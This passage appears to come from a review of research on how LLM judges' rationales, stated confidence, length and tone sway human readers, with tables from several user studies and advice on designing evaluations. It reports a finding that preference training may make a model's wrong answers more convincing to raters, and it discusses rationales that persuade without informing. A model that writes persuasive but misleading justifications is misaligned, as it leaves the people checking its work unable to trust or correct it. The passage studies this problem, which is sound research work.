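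The judge's reasoning and verdict made crowdworkers less accurate on the sentences it had got wrong, even though they had read in several places that the output could mislead them. The drop in accuracy was large even when Jain and colleagues offered to double the hourly pay of anyone who got at least 80% of their ratings right.

By a later round, many crowdworkers had practiced the task, and their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the doubtful sentences, the quotations no longer helped, and adding the assistant's verdict and confidence made people less accurate than they were alone.

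On the full set, someone who accepted every verdict from this judge would still have been right 87.7% of the time, more often than the average crowdworker working alone. Deferring to the judge does harm mainly in the doubtful cases, where people's own judgment is better.

### Arguments on both sides

If one-sided reasons persuade people of wrong verdicts, an obvious remedy is to add the case against the verdict. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so most could follow an argument about physics, chemistry or mathematics but could not solve the problems themselves.

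Each person saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and decided whether each was correct. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of that trace, an explanation of why the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | Rated helpful |
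|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 64.0% |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

These figures only weakly support the abstract's claim that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations increase acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong answers by 3.8, but with about 100 judgments in each group, the 3.8-point difference has a margin of error of about 14 points. The reasoning trace did not raise acceptance of wrong answers.

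The paper, however, defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and by that measure it was highest when people saw no explanation. It was 47.3% without an explanation, 43.9% with a one-sided explanation and 41.9% with a trace. Accuracy was also lowest without an explanation.

In their significance tests, Palod and colleagues compared the other conditions only with the two-sided one. People were more likely to accept wrong answers with a one-sided explanation than with arguments on both sides (p = 0.017), although a strict correction for the four comparisons on this outcome would raise that to 0.068. The difference between no explanation and arguments on both sides could easily be chance (p = 0.156). The study is therefore modest evidence that two-sided arguments are safer than one-sided ones, but it does not show that one-sided explanations are worse than none.

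People rated the one-sided explanation helpful most often, and it also led them to accept the most wrong answers. Asking users what they like is therefore a risky way to choose a rationale.

Two-sided arguments did less well with the DeepMind judge. One group of crowdworkers saw two complete outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. They were 64.9% accurate, compared with 67.3% for people working alone, a difference that could be chance. The arguments didn't help when the judge was right or hurt when it was wrong, so people may have ignored them. Jain and colleagues note that this group had twice as much to read as any other, and that they had not trained the model to argue both sides. They also cite earlier research, including work by Si and colleagues, in which contrasting explanations made people rely less on wrong advice but also reject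 more right advice.

The case against a verdict is probably most useful when it gives readers something to check. In an example from Palod and colleagues, the model had solved an integral correctly, and the case against its answer listed possible slips, such as forgetting a factor of one half. A reader who can't do the integral learns little from that. If a judge wrongly passed the Suez paragraph, an argument that "the canal may have opened in 1869" would give the reader a date to look up.

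### Length and tone

A rationale can also persuade through features that have nothing to do with its argument. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was right after reading its explanation. The questions were academic multiple-choice questions or trivia. The researchers compared people's estimates with the model's own confidence, which they took from its token probabilities, and measured two gaps:

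- The calibration gap is how much worse people's confidence matches the answers' accuracy than the model's confidence does.
- The discrimination gap is how much worse people's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. This resembles some LLM judges' preference for longer answers, and it gives evaluators a reason to limit the length of rationales.

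The researchers then had the models open their explanations with words expressing low, medium or high certainty. Both gaps narrowed when the wording matched the model's confidence.

Tone affects how carefully people read. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues showed each of 800 people one scene with a picture, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the model's rationale. They had inserted an error into most of the rationales. Participants said whether they noticed an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

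| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Leaves out an important step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradicts itself | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Contains an invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

With confident wording, such as "definitely" or "it is evident that", the odds that people reported an error were about 39% lower than with neutral wording. Confident wording had no measurable effect on agreement or trust, so a survey that measured only trust would have missed the difference. The estimate combines results for sound and flawed reasoning, so part of the drop may be people reporting fewer errors that weren't there.

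Agreement and trust were strongly correlated (0.82), and people who reported an error tended to trust the system less (−0.45). Park and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people who agree with a verdict don't examine the reasoning behind it. But people answered the question about errors first, and those who found an error had good reason to trust the system less, so the correlations can't show which explanation is right.

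The result for omissions is more worrying because about 60% of people missed them. A judge's rationale for "correct" can easily leave something out. For the Suez paragraph, the judge might confirm that de Lesseps directed the digging and that ships no longer had to round Africa, without mentioning the date. Everything in such a rationale is true, so a reader has to notice what is missing.

### Evidence within reach

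Showing people reasons doesn't always make them accept more wrong verdicts. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI verdict of true or false. Half the verdicts were wrong. People could use the verdict or say the claim needed more research, and they could open two documents the AI had relied on. One group saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the AI's level of certainty, and a third saw no reasons.

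| What people saw with the verdict | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | People who opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The differences in how often people used the verdicts were not statistically significant. This is good evidence against a very large effect, but by a rough calculation, the experiment couldn't rule out that giving reasons raised the use of wrong verdicts by about 10 points.

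The reasons replaced some reading of the evidence. People who reported more trust in the AI also used the documents less when making decisions (a correlation of −0.29). Relying on the reasons is a sensible way to save time if they summarise the documents accurately, but it can mislead the reader if they don't.

Readers were also more likely to use a verdict when the AI displayed high certainty, even though Warren and colleagues had chosen the claims so that high certainty was equally common among right and wrong verdicts. People used 62.6% of the verdicts with a certainty above 50% but only 46.5% of those below it. An evaluator should therefore check that a judge's confidence predicts whether its verdicts are right before showing that confidence to anyone.

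Sunnie Kim and others presented an experiment on this at a human-computer interaction conference in 2025. According to Palod and colleagues, it found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether right or wrong, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. Warren and colleagues add that people clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time, and suggest that the sources may have helped more by looking credible than through their content.

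The way the evidence appeared probably explains much of the contrast. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, the documents opened on the same page as the verdict, and 64% of people opened both for every claim. The task also steered people away from searching on their own. Someone reading a judge's verdict at work may be in more of a hurry.

### Measuring whether readers can spot errors

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single score for how well reasons help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Raters first judge answers without reasons. This sorts the answers into four groups, depending on whether the answer is right and whether the rater judged it correctly. Raters then judge the answers with the model's reasons, and the score is the average of their accuracies in the four groups.

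Because each group has equal weight, a rater who accepts everything scores only 0.5, however often the model is right. The groups also keep good results on easy cases from hiding poor results on hard ones. But the score does not subtract how well raters would do without the reasons, so a high score alone doesn't prove that the reasons helped.

The researchers used three language models as raters for most of their scores and ran a small study with people for comparison. Nineteen undergraduates judged answers to competition mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time without the model's reasons and 80.9% with them. With about 150 judgments per condition, the 2.7-point drop could easily be chance. The students could often work out the answer themselves, so the reasons added little.

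Zhu and colleagues then followed two small models through training, including preference training, in which a model learns to write the kind of answer graders prefer. These are the results for one of them, Tulu 3.1, on school mathematics problems.

| | Before preference training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 65.9% | 82.2% |
| Raters' accuracy on right answers they would accept without reasons | 95.5% | 97.7% |
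| Raters' accuracy on right answers they would reject without reasons | 87.2% | 88.9% |
| Raters' accuracy on wrong answers they would accept without reasons | 71.7% | 60.2% |
| Raters' accuracy on wrong answers they would reject without reasons | 87.2% | 82.4% |
| Balanced score | 0.854 | 0.823 |

The model improved a lot, but raters became worse at catching its remaining errors. Across both models and four benchmarks, raters generally became more willing to accept answers. Their accuracy fell in 14 of the 16 groups of wrong answers and rose in 14 of the 16 groups of right answers.

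The researchers suggest that preference training makes wrong answers sound more convincing. Alternatively, the improved model may have made mistakes only on harder problems, where errors are harder to spot however the model writes. Comparing only the questions the model got wrong both before and after training would help separate the two explanations. The raters were language models, so people may respond differently.

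Changing the style of the reasons did not reliably help. When a model rewrote them as numbered steps, in a more professional style or in simpler language, scores rose on some benchmarks and fell on others. Adding information worked better. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim in the reasons, and notes marked the ones it considered false or could not verify. Like the quotations in the DeepMind experiment, these notes gave raters new information, and they raised the balanced score by 0.026 to 0.086.

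Hedged wording helped people in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues but did little here. In most settings, hedging every answer worked at least as well as hedging only those the model was least confident in. This may be because Steyvers and colleagues chose questions for which the models' confidence was spread evenly from low to high, so the hedges could help people tell which answers to doubt.

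### Reviewers who see the judge's verdict first

Evaluators often show people a judge's output and ask whether they agree, which can inflate agreement with the judge. On the 280 doubtful sentences in Jain and colleagues' study, ratings from people working alone matched the judge's verdicts about 58% of the time, compared with about 74% for ratings from people who saw the judge's quotations, reasoning and verdict.

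The judge's verdicts were the same in both cases, and people's accuracy had risen by only 2.5 points. An evaluator who treated the second set of ratings as the truth would conclude that the judge was right on 74% of these sentences, when it was right on 60.5%. Ratings from people who saw only the search results and quotations would have put the figure at about 62%, close to the judge's real accuracy.

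People who label answers to test a judge should therefore label them before they see its verdict or reasons. If they need help with the research, the judge can supply quotations without its conclusion. The same applies to reviewers who receive the cases a judge is unsure about, because the purpose of asking them is to get an independent opinion.

A company can show reviewers the judge's rationale after they have recorded their own labels. Reviewers can then change a label if the rationale points to a real mistake. If the company keeps both labels, it can measure how often the rationale changed reviewers' minds, and it can check against evidence whether the changes were improvements.

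### Rationales for scores

In all of these experiments, people accepted or rejected an answer or verdict, or estimated whether it was right. None of the experiments tested how reasons affect people's acceptance of a graded score, compared reasons for a verdict with reasons for a score on the same answers, or had human graders score an answer after seeing a judge's score. The experiment by Park and colleagues comes closest, because people can reasonably disagree about a moral verdict, as they can about the quality of an answer.

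Scores may be harder for readers to resist than true/false verdicts. A number shown in advance tends to pull people's own estimates towards it, and a grader can move from 5 to 6 without feeling that they have changed their mind. But readers might defer less on quality than on facts, because someone with no idea when the Suez Canal opened may still have a firm opinion about whether a letter is tactful.

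Warranted trust also needs a different definition for scores, since no single score is right. One option is to measure how close the reader's score is to the average of a large panel. Suppose the panel's average for an answer is 5 out of 10, a reader working alone gives it 4, and the judge gives it 8. The judge's rationale helps if it moves the reader to 5, but if it moves them to 7, they end up further from the panel than they started.

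An experiment could test verdicts and scores on the same set of answers. A judge would give each answer an honest verdict and score, with reasons for both. It would also write reasons for the opposite verdict and for a score three points higher or lower than its own. Readers would see either the honest or the altered judgment, with or without the reasons, and then give their own verdict or score. Converting the scores to pass or fail would make the two formats comparable. If the reasons moved readers towards the altered judgments as much as towards the honest ones, they would be persuading readers without informing them.
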